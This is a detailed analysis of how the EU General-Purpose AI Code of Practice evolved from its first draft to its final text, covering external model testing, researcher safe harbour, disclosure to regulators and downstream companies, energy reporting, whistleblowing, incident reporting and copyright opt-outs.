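Soder and Oueslati argued that optional testing would prolong the shortage of evaluators, because few organisations will hire specialists and build secure facilities if their only possible customers can decline testing. They said mandatory testing would give new evaluators the certainty to enter the market, and the resulting competition would lower costs for smaller developers, which cannot hire their own biologists and cybersecurity experts. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, and governments to fund them.

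They expected companies that build products on these models to benefit as well. A carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up usually has to accept a large AI developer's terms. An independent test could give the start-up information about the model that it has no power to demand, but only if the results were published. The Code does not require evaluators' reports to be public.

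Both sides were probably right about the shortage of testers, one in the short term and the other in the long term. Requiring outside testing cannot produce more qualified biosecurity testers within a few months, but without steady demand there may be no more of them in five years than there are now. Exempting companies that search and find nobody deals with the immediate shortage while keeping up demand. Soder and Oueslati accepted such an exemption, provided the company had searched for four weeks.

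### Who qualifies, and what they can see

The second draft introduced a definition of a qualified assessor. An assessor could qualify either by being recognised by the AI Office or by meeting four criteria: expertise in the risk, skill in testing models, adequate information security, and independence from the provider. Government bodies could qualify, and assessors did not have to be based in the EU, which left room for bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

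The third draft gave examples of expertise, such as a relevant doctorate, having developed a widely used test, or three years of work in the field. It also required assessors to protect any confidential information they needed to access. The chairs explained that some stakeholders worried about assessors who would not respect trade secrets. A company could refuse such an assessor, even if that left it with nobody to test its model.

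Samwald and colleagues kept these requirements in the final text but dropped the option of recognition by the AI Office. The final text defines "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company or its associates. This does not seem to rule out paying the evaluator. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one AI developer would have trouble meeting the definition, but one with many clients could qualify. The company still chooses the evaluator and must explain the choice in its Model Report.

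The rules on access became more detailed with each draft. The second draft committed companies to providing enough time, model access, engineering support and computing power, but only to "working towards" deeper access to a model's internal workings. The third draft required companies to give deeper access where a test needed it, but to provide only "the lowest level of access sufficient" for rigorous work.

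The final text dropped that phrase. Evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. That version matters because a model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may still be able to do so, and a thief or a skilled user could remove the refusal. The third draft gave 20 business days as an example of enough time, and the final text made this a minimum that is "appropriate" for most tests.

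A company could still undermine a test by giving evaluators too little access, then reporting that they found nothing. The final text therefore requires the company to describe the evaluators' access in its Model Report or have them send this information directly to the AI Office. The company must also include any available reports from the evaluators, subject to confidentiality, and let the evaluators control the publication of their findings. It may not store or analyse test prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder for the company to train the model to pass the test.

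### A new model and its successor

Suppose a company develops a model that is well ahead of everything on the market in all four areas on the mandatory list, and identifies no other systemic risks. Four months later, it wants to release a successor that scores slightly higher on hacking tests and the same on tests for the other three risks.

| Version | New frontier model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
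| First draft | Outside testing, with the extent unclear | The same |
| Second draft | Outside assessment of all four risks | Outside assessment of cyber offence, unless the company can show no added risk |
| Third draft | Outside assessment of all four risks | Outside assessment of all four risks |
| Final text | Outside model evaluations for all four risks | Outside model evaluations for cyber offence, or none if the gain is minor |

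The third draft is the strictest for the successor because it applied the exemption to the model as a whole. One higher score meant the model was not similarly safe, so outsiders had to assess every identified risk again. The final text applies the exemption to each risk separately. This is a sensible use of scarce evaluators, since a small gain in hacking ability doesn't justify repeating months of testing for biological weapons risk.

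The other change is harder to defend. The final text lets a company disregard "minor increases in capabilities" if they do not materially increase the risk. The company makes that judgment itself, but must include a safety margin and justify the comparison in its Model Report. The text does not clearly stop a company from comparing each new model with the one just before it, so a series of small gains could add up to a large one without any of the models needing an outside test.

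A company can also choose as its safe point of comparison some models that never went through the Code's process. The third draft allowed this for models released before 2 May 2025, and the final text moved the cutoff to 10 July, when the chapter was published. A close successor to a model released in June 2025 could therefore avoid outside testing even if no outsider had tested the older model. If the older model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another comparison or complete the assessments it skipped.

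If the successor were instead a compressed version of the first model, with equal or lower scores and the same safeguards, the company could avoid outside testing under every version of the Code except the first draft.

#### If nobody is available

Suppose the company finds only one evaluator qualified to test the new frontier model for biological risks, and that evaluator is not free until after the planned launch. The second and third drafts excused companies that failed to "identify" a qualified assessor, but this company has identified one. The final text excuses companies that "fail to appoint" one despite searching early and promptly notifying the evaluators they find, so the company would have a better argument for launching without outside testing.

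Under the second draft, a provider without outside testing could have relied on its own tests and written a justification. Under the third draft and the final text, it also has to count the lack of outside testing as uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. That uncertainty should be enough to stop the release if the provider's own tests show that the model is just below a dangerous level, but it may make no difference if the results are far below that level.

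### Protection for researchers after release

Many flaws are discovered only after release, when more people try a model in more ways. But a researcher who tricks a model into giving dangerous instructions may break the company's terms of use, and the company could sue or close the researcher's account. A safe harbour is a promise not to take these steps against researchers who follow certain rules.

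| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Sufficient" | "Secure and non-restrictive" | Through an API, with free credits for non-commercial research | Free and "adequate" |
| Versions with fewer safeguards | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Protection | Assurances of non-retaliation, as an example | Safe harbour | No legal or technical retaliation | No legal or technical retaliation |
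| Longest normal wait before publishing | Not stated | 60 days, in a KPI | 30 days | 30 business days |

The third draft limited researchers' access in some ways but expanded it in another. After stakeholders objected to "non-restrictive access", the chairs introduced access through an API, an interface that lets researchers send a model questions from their own software without receiving a copy of it. Companies could also set stricter criteria for access to versions with fewer safeguards, but this draft was the first to require access to those versions at all.

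In the final text, the promise covers evaluators who follow the company's disclosure procedure and do not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse user data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. The company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. That limit is longer than the third draft's but shorter than the second draft's 60 days. The company can ask for more time in exceptional cases, such as when publication would make an attack easier.

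The protection covers "the independent external evaluators", which seems to mean those a company has admitted under its published criteria, so a student who finds a flaw in a public chatbot without applying first may have no protection. The final text also removes the duty to give evaluators access for any risk on which the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The third draft had no such exemption after release. An exemption at that stage would prevent researchers from using this access to check whether the company's comparison was right.

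### Which requests led to which exemptions?

The best evidence of providers' influence is for the exemptions in the second draft, which narrowed the testing duty. The chairs said that providers were worried about a shortage of assessors, unnecessary tests and pre-approval, and that they had revised the measure to address stakeholders' concerns. But the chairs had asked about exemptions in the first draft, so some would probably have appeared anyway. They also reported that some respondents wanted the duty to be entirely voluntary, which they refused, while others wanted it stricter.

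For the third draft, the chairs documented that stakeholders' concerns led to several concessions. They did not say which stakeholders, but the concerns often point to companies:

- The right to refuse evaluators who would not protect trade secrets probably came from providers, since they were the ones worried about having to work with them.
- The exemption for "safely derived" models followed "some stakeholder's feedback". Companies would save the most from it, so they are the probable source.
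- A grace period until 2 November 2025 answered continued complaints that there were too few assessors. Providers had raised this concern about the first draft and probably did so again.

The final text dropped the grace period. The rule became stricter on paper, but this made little difference because the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. The text kept the protection of trade secrets. *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (Agence Europe, 2025) reports that after the Code was published, BSA, a software industry group that represents companies such as Microsoft and Adobe, praised its protections for trade secrets in general.

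The change from "non-restrictive" to API access matches Microsoft's complaint and may have come from Microsoft, but the company's paper was quoting the draft, so other critics could have used the same phrase. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2025) shows that the paper went to the German economy ministry on 10 February 2025, almost four weeks after the survey closed. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) shows that the sender's registration number belongs to Microsoft Deutschland GmbH. Microsoft also wanted bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and similar schemes recognised in the Code as alternatives to open access. The final text lists bug bounties as one way to monitor a model, but companies still have to give outside evaluators access.

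The chairs tightened the external testing duty most in the third draft, when they extended it to all identified risks, but they did not explain why. Some respondents to the first draft had demanded mandatory testing, and they or like-minded respondents to the second draft may have prompted the change. The chairs may also have decided on their own that the second draft's test was too easy to pass.

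The request and the final text match more closely on the search for an assessor. The third draft mentioned, only as an example, a public call lasting at least two weeks. Nine days after that draft was published, Soder and Oueslati asked for a four-week search, and the final text's example is 20 business days, which is four weeks. Companies had little reason to ask for a longer search, so supporters of mandatory testing probably brought about the change. Soder and Oueslati's paper may have prompted it, but others may have made the same request, and the chairs were already using 20 business days as their figure for adequate testing time.

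No published source explains why the final text makes an allowance for minor gains or why "identify" became "appoint". Both changes help companies, and *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reported that a few leading US companies had exclusive access to a late version of the text. Companies may have influenced the changes, but the chairs could also have made them to keep the duty workable while evaluators were scarce.

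## What must companies disclose, and to whom?

Few people who depend on an AI model will test it, so they rely on what its developer tells them. The Code sets disclosure duties towards the AI Office, companies that build on the model, the developer's own employees and the public. Between the first draft and the final text, disclosures to the AI Office became subject to fixed deadlines. Developers were given a time limit for answering companies that build on their models, but no longer had to give them as much detail. The promises to employees and the public became weaker.

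| Audience | First draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Documentation on request, Frameworks, reports on each model, incidents and near-misses | Much the same, with deadlines for Frameworks, Model Reports and incidents |
| Downstream companies | Information on 11 listed items | Information listed in a form, and answers to further questions within 14 days |
| Employees | Whistleblowing channels and protections, and notice of an AI Office mailbox | Protection from retaliation, as one example of a healthy risk culture |
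| Public | Frameworks and reports, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

The duties on Frameworks, Model Reports, incidents and whistleblowers apply only to providers of models with systemic risk.

### From a table to a form

The European Commission's first draft listed 15 items of documentation in a table that showed who should receive each one. The AI Office and national authorities could request 13 of them, and downstream companies were to get 11. Only the authorities could see how a company had designed and tested its model, or how much computing power and energy it had used. Only downstream companies got details of the software and hardware that the model works with.

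The third draft replaced the table with the Model Documentation Form, which the chairs called "user-friendly" because it put everything in one place. In the first draft, they had already asked what a standard template for safety documentation might look like, and said they intended to combine it with the other documentation duties to reduce costs. The idea of a form therefore probably came from the chairs, although participants may have influenced its contents.

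The final text makes the form itself optional. A company can record the information in another format, as long as it covers everything in the form. Three items show how the contents changed:

| Item | First draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Total, and the number active when the model runs, for both audiences | Rounded total for the AI Office, size range for downstream companies |
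| Training data | Sources, the share from each and processing for both audiences; amount and bias checks for the AI Office only | Types, sources and curation for both audiences; amount, selection and bias checks for the AI Office only |
| Energy use | Energy consumed and the method of assessing it, for the AI Office only | Energy used in training, for the AI Office only, with an exception for missing data |

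If a model has 73.4 billion parameters, the AI Office learns that it has about 73 billion, while a downstream company may learn only that it has between 50 and 100 billion. This matters little to the downstream company. If it runs the model on its own computers, it has the weights and can count the parameters itself. If it uses the model over the internet, price, speed and test results matter more. Competitors would gain more from an exact figure, which would help them estimate what the model costs to run.

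But the Act's annex on information for downstream companies specifically lists the number of parameters, so accepting a range is a generous reading of that requirement. Google had asked for ranges, and its request may have influenced the change.

The change to training data disclosure matters more to downstream companies. Under the first draft, they would have learned what fraction of the data came from each source. Under the final text, the model's provider mainly ticks the types of source it used, such as web crawling, user data or licensed datasets. A start-up building a medical chatbot can find out that a model was trained partly on public websites, but not whether they supplied 5% or 95% of the data. That share could affect how carefully the start-up needs to check the model's medical claims.

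These cuts may reflect requests from providers, but they may also reflect the Act itself, which already protects trade secrets in the article that requires companies to inform downstream businesses.

The requirements for the acceptable use policy, a developer's rules on what customers may do with a model, also became less detailed. The first draft prescribed what the policy had to contain, including the grounds for suspending a user and an acknowledgement that downstream companies had read and agreed to it. On the final form, companies provide a link to the policy, a copy of it, or a statement that none exists. This is closer to the Act, which requires providers to document the policies that apply but does not specify their contents.

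#### Who can ask

The first draft had companies prepare documentation to give the AI Office and national authorities on request, as the Act requires. Under the European Commission's third draft, national authorities had to make their requests through the AI Office, and only when "strictly necessary" for their supervision. The draft's main example was a high-risk system that one company had built on another's model. For instance, a national regulator investigating a biased hiring tool would ask the AI Office to get the documentation from the model's developer.

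This arrangement spares developers from separate requests by 27 countries, but it can also slow down an investigation. The chairs justified it by citing articles of the Act that give the AI Office its supervisory role and let national authorities ask it for help. The change therefore more likely came from the Act than from lobbying, though developers had an obvious interest in dealing with one regulator.

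The final text gives downstream companies a firmer right to answers than the first draft did. A developer must publish contact details for requests and provide further information that a downstream company needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. The first draft required developers to make the listed information available but set no deadline for answering questions.

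A deadline for answering matters most to small companies, which have little power to make a large developer respond. They may have asked for it, but the drafters could also have added it on their own, since a time limit is an obvious way to make a legal duty workable. The developer can still withhold trade secrets, and disputes will probably be about what a customer "needs" to know.

### Energy use and the Ombudsman's decision

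Of the three items, only energy led to a formal complaint. Under the first draft, companies were to document their energy consumption and how they assessed it, with details such as hardware location, energy sources and estimated emissions. The draft allowed for the Commission to set a common measurement method later.

On the final form, companies report the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours. A company that does not know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources it used. If it cannot estimate the figure because a supplier of computing power or hardware has not provided critical information, it may leave the figure out and state what information is missing.

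For a model in service, companies use the form to report the amount of computation needed for a benchmark task instead of the energy used, because energy use also depends on the hardware. This measure makes models easier to compare, but it does not show how much electricity a popular model uses in a year.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, called the exception for missing data a loophole that violates the Act. On 29 July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* that Lagodinsky wanted the Commission to fix the loophole when assessing whether the Code was adequate. Three days later, the AI Office and the AI Board published their assessment that the Code was adequate.

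Lagodinsky had a strong legal argument. The Act requires companies to give their known or estimated energy consumption, so a company that lacks the data can provide an estimate. The German regulator's page *Energy and resource efficiency* (Bundesnetzagentur) explains that a company can estimate an unknown figure from the computing resources it used.

A company can also easily make a rough estimate of its energy use. If it rents 1,000 chips for 1,000 hours and each chip draws 0.7 kilowatts, the chips use about 700 megawatt-hours, before cooling and other overheads. The company may not know how efficient the data centre is, but it should know which chips it rented and for how long, because it paid for them.

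The exception makes sense only in rare cases, such as when a supplier will not reveal what hardware it used. Leaving the figure blank may then be more useful than inventing one. But the form lets the company decide when information is "critical", so a company could use the exception even when it could make a rough estimate.

The exception was probably not written for Google, although Google had asked for less detail on energy. A company that owns its data centres can measure its own electricity use, so it can hardly attribute missing data to a supplier. The exception is more useful to companies that rent computing power, including many smaller developers. These companies may have asked for it, or the chairs may have foreseen the problem themselves.

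#### What the Ombudsman did

Lagodinsky took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Bertuzzi's *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* (2025) reported the complaint on 30 October. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026), the Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026.

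The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it to match the Act. In *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* (European Ombudsman, 2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to explain this position and respond to the specific concerns about energy. She also asked how it would decide whether to approve the Code through an implementing act, a binding decision that would give the Code general validity across the EU. Lagodinsky had suggested such an act so that the Code would apply uniformly.

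The Commission's position is understandable, since independent experts had written the Code and companies were deciding whether to sign that text. But if the Commission can assess only the whole Code, a provision that conflicts with the Act can remain because the rest is good enough, and nobody has a clear duty to correct it until the next review.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) describes the outcome as encouragement to the Commission. The Ombudsman cannot annul or rewrite the Code, so the exception remains in the final text. The decision does not settle whether the exception is lawful, which is for the courts to decide.

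The wording still supports part of the complaint. Anjinho would have had little reason to encourage the Commission to fulfil the Act's energy objectives if the Code had already achieved them. The decision implies that the final text cannot by itself produce the energy data lawmakers wanted, and that the Commission is responsible for obtaining what is missing.

The Commission can do this without reopening the Code. The Act lets it set methods for measuring and calculating energy use, and a standard method would give companies fewer excuses for not estimating theirs. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reported that the Commission was consulting developers until 15 May for a study on the Act's energy objectives and a possible energy label.

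Any improvement may also take time to affect older models. The law firm White & Case notes in *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* that providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models launched before 2 August 2025. Even then, the Code requires companies to disclose energy figures only to the authorities, though it encourages them to consider publishing their documentation.

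### Publishing Frameworks and Model Reports

Measure 22 of the first draft required companies to publish their Frameworks and their reports on each model. The chairs argued that the science of assessing AI risks was still young, and that publication would help others understand and reduce those risks. A company could redact a passage only if publishing it would substantially increase systemic risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", so a trade secret alone did not justify a redaction.

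The chairs already had doubts about the measure. They asked which kinds of openness might increase risk, and how burdensome publication would be when many companies already published model cards (short documents describing a model and its test results). They eased the duty in the second draft after providers objected, so the providers' influence on the change is documented.

The providers' argument that the duty went beyond the Act has some force, because Article 55 does not mention publishing safety documents. The final text addresses this by requiring publication only if, and as far as, it is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, which the Act does require. Google had asked for a similar limit, but the second draft had already partly granted it.

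Where the condition applies, a company has to publish only a summary. For a Model Report, the summary must outline the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment. The company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it no longer has to weigh commercial secrecy against the benefit to society. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed assessment.

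Suppose tests show that a new model gives inexperienced hackers substantial help. Under the first draft, the company would have published its report without any instructions that could help attackers. Outside researchers could have checked which tests it ran and how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities. Under the final text, the company could publish a few pages saying that it found a higher risk of cyber offence and added safeguards. Readers might not have enough evidence to challenge that conclusion.

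The AI Office sees much more. Companies must give it their Frameworks and Model Reports unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions. They must also send it any new or updated Framework within five business days. But officials cannot assume that a Model Report is the same document that persuaded the company's managers, because the chairs removed the rule that would have guaranteed this.

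The deadline for Model Reports also became more flexible. The first draft required a company to send its report before making the decision the report covered, particularly a decision to put a new model on the market. The final text normally requires the report by the time of release, but lets a company send it up to 15 business days later if it acts in good faith and provides an interim report immediately. The public could be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office has the full case for its safety.

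This flexibility probably matters most to companies that release models often and finish testing shortly before launch. It also fits the chairs' earlier assurance to providers that the Code would not create a prior approval system. Providers may have influenced the final wording, but the chairs published no explanation of why they chose it.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may know about a danger long before the AI Office does. An engineer might see that managers have ignored a worrying test result or left it out of a Model Report. Protecting whistleblowers therefore also helps to check that a company's other disclosures are accurate.

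In the first draft, Measure 19 committed companies to set up whistleblowing channels and give "appropriate" protections to the people and activities covered. Its only specific instruction was to tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints, if one was operating. The chairs asked whether they should clarify parts of the EU's whistleblowing directive or add further measures.

The European Commission's second draft kept whistleblowing as a separate item and expanded it from about half a page to around two pages. The draft called it a "commitment" instead of a "measure", but the new name did not give it a higher status. The expansion is weak evidence that anyone had lobbied for it, because the chairs were still filling in an unfinished text.

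The third draft narrowed the commitment to focus on protection from retaliation. Companies promised not to retaliate against workers who gave the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks. At least once a year, companies also had to tell workers about the AI Office's mailbox, if one existed.

This promise was shorter, but in one respect it covered more than the directive. The directive protects people who report breaches of the law, while the third draft protected people who reported information about the risk itself. It could therefore cover a worker who was worried about a dangerous ability the company had not yet tested for, but who did not know whether any law had been broken.

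The final text has no separate commitment on whistleblowing. It covers the subject in a measure that requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". One example it gives is telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy. Another is not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. The forms of retaliation it describes include dismissal, demotion, legal action and a hostile working environment.

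The final text's description is better than the earlier ones, but its duty is weaker. Under the third draft, a company that dismissed an engineer for warning the AI Office about a systemic risk would have broken a direct promise. Under the final text, the company could argue that it promotes a healthy risk culture in other ways, such as anonymous staff surveys. The AI Office could treat the dismissal as strong evidence against that claim, but it would have to judge the company's culture as a whole.

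Article 87 of the Act also protects employees who report infringements, by applying the whistleblowing directive to their reports whether or not their company signs the Code. The weaker wording in the Code's final text therefore matters most when employees warn about risks that may not involve an infringement.

The final text has fewer commitments overall, which could explain why whistleblowing no longer has its own heading, but not why the promise on whistleblowing became an example. Companies wanted lighter duties and may have asked for this change, or the chairs may have doubted that Article 55, which concerns risks from models, gave them a firm basis for rules on employment.

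### Serious incidents and near-misses

The deadlines for reporting incidents became much stricter. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the first draft repeated this phrase without defining it. The chairs asked what should count as a serious incident and how to tell when a model had indirectly caused one.

The final text sets a deadline for the first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

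| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

If the incident continues, the company must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the harm, the chain of events, the evidence that the model was involved, and what the company has done or plans to do in response.

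Most of these deadlines probably come from the Act, which already sets limits of two, ten and 15 days for comparable incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The chairs could apply the same limits to models. The five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches was new, and it fits the chairs' concern about stolen models, because a thief can copy the weights quickly and nobody can reliably recover every copy.

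Reporting deadlines are of little use if a developer never hears about an incident, so the final text requires developers to look for incidents and to tell downstream companies and users how to report them. Suitable sources include media reports, research papers and incident databases. Reports from users matter because a hospital might use a small firm's software that is built on a large developer's model. If the software's advice contributes to a patient's death, the hospital may contact only the small firm.

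The developer may need time to establish whether its model played a part in the harm. The ten days for reporting begin only when it becomes aware of the model's involvement, so a slow investigation delays the report. But the developer cannot wait for proof, because the final text requires a report once there is a reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm.

#### Near-misses

The rules on near-misses moved in the opposite direction. A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, for example because a nurse noticed that an AI tool had recommended a lethal dose. The first draft required companies to have processes for identifying both serious incidents and near-misses and reporting them to the AI Office. It also required them to notify the office if they had strong reason to believe that a substantial systemic risk might materialise.

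The final text does not require a company to file a separate incident report for a near-miss. If a serious incident happens later, the report on it must include any related pattern the company has found, which may involve earlier near-misses. The AI Office may therefore learn about the nurse's discovery only after the tool has harmed a patient. A near-miss can also be a reason for the company to reassess its Framework.

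The loss of near-miss reporting matters because near-misses can expose a fault while there is still time to fix it. They are also more common than disasters, so they give investigators more examples to learn from. But a model with hundreds of millions of users could produce a great many borderline cases. Without a clear definition of a near-miss, companies might flood the AI Office with trivial reports or decide that almost nothing qualified.

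The Act requires reports only of serious incidents, so the chairs had a legal as well as a practical reason to limit the duty. Companies that complained about cumbersome reporting would also have welcomed the change and may have influenced it, but they did not get the two-day deadline or the monthly updates removed.

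## How did the copyright rules change?

Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, who wrote the Code's copyright chapter, weakened most of its rules in the third draft. In the final text, they made several rules stricter, including those on opt-outs and piracy websites, but dropped the duty to check datasets that a company gets from someone else. Every provider that signs the chapter takes on the same commitments, whatever the size of its model.

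### Text and data mining, opt-outs and robots.txt

Training a model involves copying huge amounts of text, images and sound, much of it under copyright. In the EU, a company needs the rightsholder's permission to copy protected work unless an exception applies. AI companies rely on a 2019 directive's exception for text and data mining, which means using software to analyse digital content for information such as patterns and trends.

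The exception applies only if the company has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not opted out by reserving the right to mine it. If a newspaper puts an article on an open page without opting out, a company can copy it for mining without asking or paying. If the newspaper opts out, the company needs a licence, which the newspaper can charge for.

It is disputed whether the exception covers training generative models at all. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* mentions a European Parliament report arguing that it does not. The Code leaves that question to the courts.

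Under the AI Act, a provider's copyright policy must "identify and comply with" opt-outs, but the Act does not specify how rightsholders should express them. The best-known method is robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers (programs that collect web pages) which parts of a website to avoid. It is simple and widely used, but it was not designed for AI training. In the survey response it sent to the European AI Office in November 2024, COMMUNIA, the group that campaigns for the public domain, listed several weaknesses:

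- Only the people who run a website can edit the file, and they often don't own the rights to what is on it.
- The file has to block each crawler by name, so a publisher needs to know which crawlers exist.
- It cannot express a general refusal of AI training that applies to every crawler.
- It does not work well for music and film, or for media files embedded in other pages.

A photographer who sells a picture to a newspaper cannot change the newspaper's robots.txt. The photographer could put an opt-out in the picture's metadata (information stored in the image file), but the opt-out protects the picture only if crawlers read and obey it. Much of the argument about the Code was over how firmly companies had to promise to read and obey such opt-outs.

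### The four texts

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party datasets | "Reasonable" checks before signing a contract | Reasonable efforts to obtain and test assurances, or to check samples | Reasonable efforts to learn whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No duty |
| Lawful access | Ensure it | Reasonable efforts to ensure it | Do not bypass technical barriers such as paywalls | Do not bypass technical barriers such as paywalls |
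| Piracy websites | Reasonable measures to exclude them | Reasonable measures to exclude widely known ones | Reasonable efforts to exclude those recognised by courts or authorities | Exclude those recognised by courts or authorities |
| Robots.txt | Obey | Obey | Obey | Obey |
| Other opt-outs | Best efforts | Best efforts, depending on company size | Best efforts for qualifying protocols | Obey qualifying protocols |
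| Search ranking of sites that opt out | Protect it | Protection encouraged | Protection encouraged | Protection encouraged |
| Output that copies protected works | Reasonable measures, including for downstream products | Best efforts to prevent it, and a ban on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to prevent repeated copying, and the ban | Proportionate safeguards, and the ban |
| Public information | Crawlers and opt-out measures | Crawlers, opt-out measures and a policy summary | Publication encouraged or given as an example | Crawlers and opt-out measures, with the summary encouraged |
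| Complaints | Channel encouraged | Channel required, except for small companies | Channel required, but only for breaches of the Code | The same, with a duty to act |

### The second draft went both ways

The European Commission's first draft only encouraged companies to name a contact person for rightsholders and to accept complaints. The second draft required both, but exempted small and medium-sized companies from accepting complaints. Rightsholders benefited from the change and may have asked for it, but the first draft was unfinished and the chairs might have made this part stricter anyway.

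Checks on datasets also became stricter. Under the first draft, a company had to make "reasonable" enquiries before signing a contract for a dataset. The second draft specified what to ask suppliers, including whether they had lawful access to the works. If the answers were inadequate, or the dataset was public, the company had to make reasonable efforts to examine the dataset's description and a random sample of its contents.

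Other changes favoured companies. If the same crawler collects pages for both search and AI training, a publisher that blocks it may disappear from search results. The first draft required AI companies with search engines to prevent this, while the second only encouraged them to. Google and Microsoft, which both run search engines, stood to gain from the change, but no published submission shows that either asked for it. COMMUNIA had also criticised the measure, arguing that the line between search and AI is unclear and that an opt-out specific to AI training would solve the problem better. It is therefore possible, but not established, that companies caused this softening.

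The first draft also required companies, except small and medium-sized ones, to join talks on new opt-out standards if the Commission invited them. The Commission could then publish information about solutions it expected companies to honour. The second draft made taking part voluntary and no longer gave the Commission this role. It also weakened the rule on lawful access, so that companies promised only "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure it.

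#### Two changes that open-culture groups wanted

The first draft encouraged companies to have their customers promise to prevent output "identical or recognisably similar" to protected works. COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) reports that several model providers and civil society groups opposed this at the working group meeting. They argued that the Act requires a copyright policy only from those who provide models, not from those who build products with them.

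COMMUNIA also objected that customers would need filters to block output resembling protected works, and that these filters could block lawful uses such as parody and quotation. The second draft dropped the customer promises. Providers and civil society groups probably caused this change together, since they had asked for it a few weeks earlier and rightsholders had no reason to want it.

The first draft also suggested that companies use the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List to identify piracy websites. In its survey response, COMMUNIA pointed out that the list is based on stakeholder reports and contains no findings that anyone broke the law. The second draft removed the reference to the list. COMMUNIA's objection was specific and well timed, so it may have prompted the removal, but companies whose crawlers would have had to avoid the listed sites could have raised the same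 objection.

### What each side wanted in early 2025

Corporate Europe Observatory saw lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft attacked the second draft's rules on datasets and lawful access. The companies said the rules would force them to prove that they had complied, and so would "reverse the burden of proof" on copyright. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, told a Swedish ministry that copyright was the "make or break" chapter because it concerned the data collection behind general-purpose AI models, but did not request a particular change in that remark.

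The complaint about the burden of proof was exaggerated. The draft's recitals left copyright law as it was, so the Code could not change who has to prove what in court. But companies still had a practical reason to object. The draft's KPIs would have required them to document the assurances they received and the steps they took to ensure lawful access, and a rightsholder who sued could have tried to obtain those records.

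Authors thought they already bore a burden of proof that should fall on companies. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had used writers' work without asking and "now we have to prove they used it". Nina George, also of the Council, wanted companies to list every title they had used, because otherwise authors could not complain or check whether companies had respected their opt-outs. No version of the Code required such a list.

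In late January, Kroet (2025) reported in *Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says* that a group of rightsholder organisations had warned the Commission about the second draft. EMMA, the European magazine publishers' association, published the group's joint letter to Virkkunen on its website. The letter made four main requests about the copyright measures.

| Rightsholders' request | Third draft | Final text |
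|---|---|---|
| Lawful access as a firm requirement | Narrower duty not to bypass barriers | Narrower duty not to bypass barriers |
| More than "reasonable efforts" to check datasets | Weaker checks | No checks |
| Robots.txt as only one of several ways to opt out | Best efforts for some others | Equal duty for some others |
| No exemptions for small companies | Met | Met |

Most of the exemptions for small companies were in the KPIs, so they disappeared when the chairs removed KPIs from the whole Code. But the exemption from handling complaints was in the measure itself, and the third draft removed that too. Rightsholders had asked for this and small companies had good reason to oppose it, so the letter or similar requests probably influenced the change. This is one of the few ways in which the third draft was stricter on copyright than the second.

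#### Where COMMUNIA and rightsholders disagreed

COMMUNIA agreed with rightsholders that the Code relied too heavily on robots.txt and that companies should publish more. It disagreed with them about lawful access and output.

COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that rightsholders, providers and civil society groups all questioned whether the lawful access measure complied with the directive. Rightsholders thought "reasonable efforts" was too weak a requirement. COMMUNIA wanted the measure removed as too strict, because it would have made companies actively check that their access was lawful, while a company arguably meets the directive's condition if it does not use illegal means to reach a work.

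COMMUNIA objected to the measures on output, arguing that similarity alone does not infringe copyright. A model that imitates a painter's style copies nothing that the law protects, and a close imitation may be a lawful parody. COMMUNIA also argued that the measures should be removed because the Act's copyright duty covers only the data that goes into a model. The first argument is strong. The second is weaker because the Act requires a policy to comply with copyright law and mentions opt-outs "in particular", which suggests that the policy must cover more than opt-outs.

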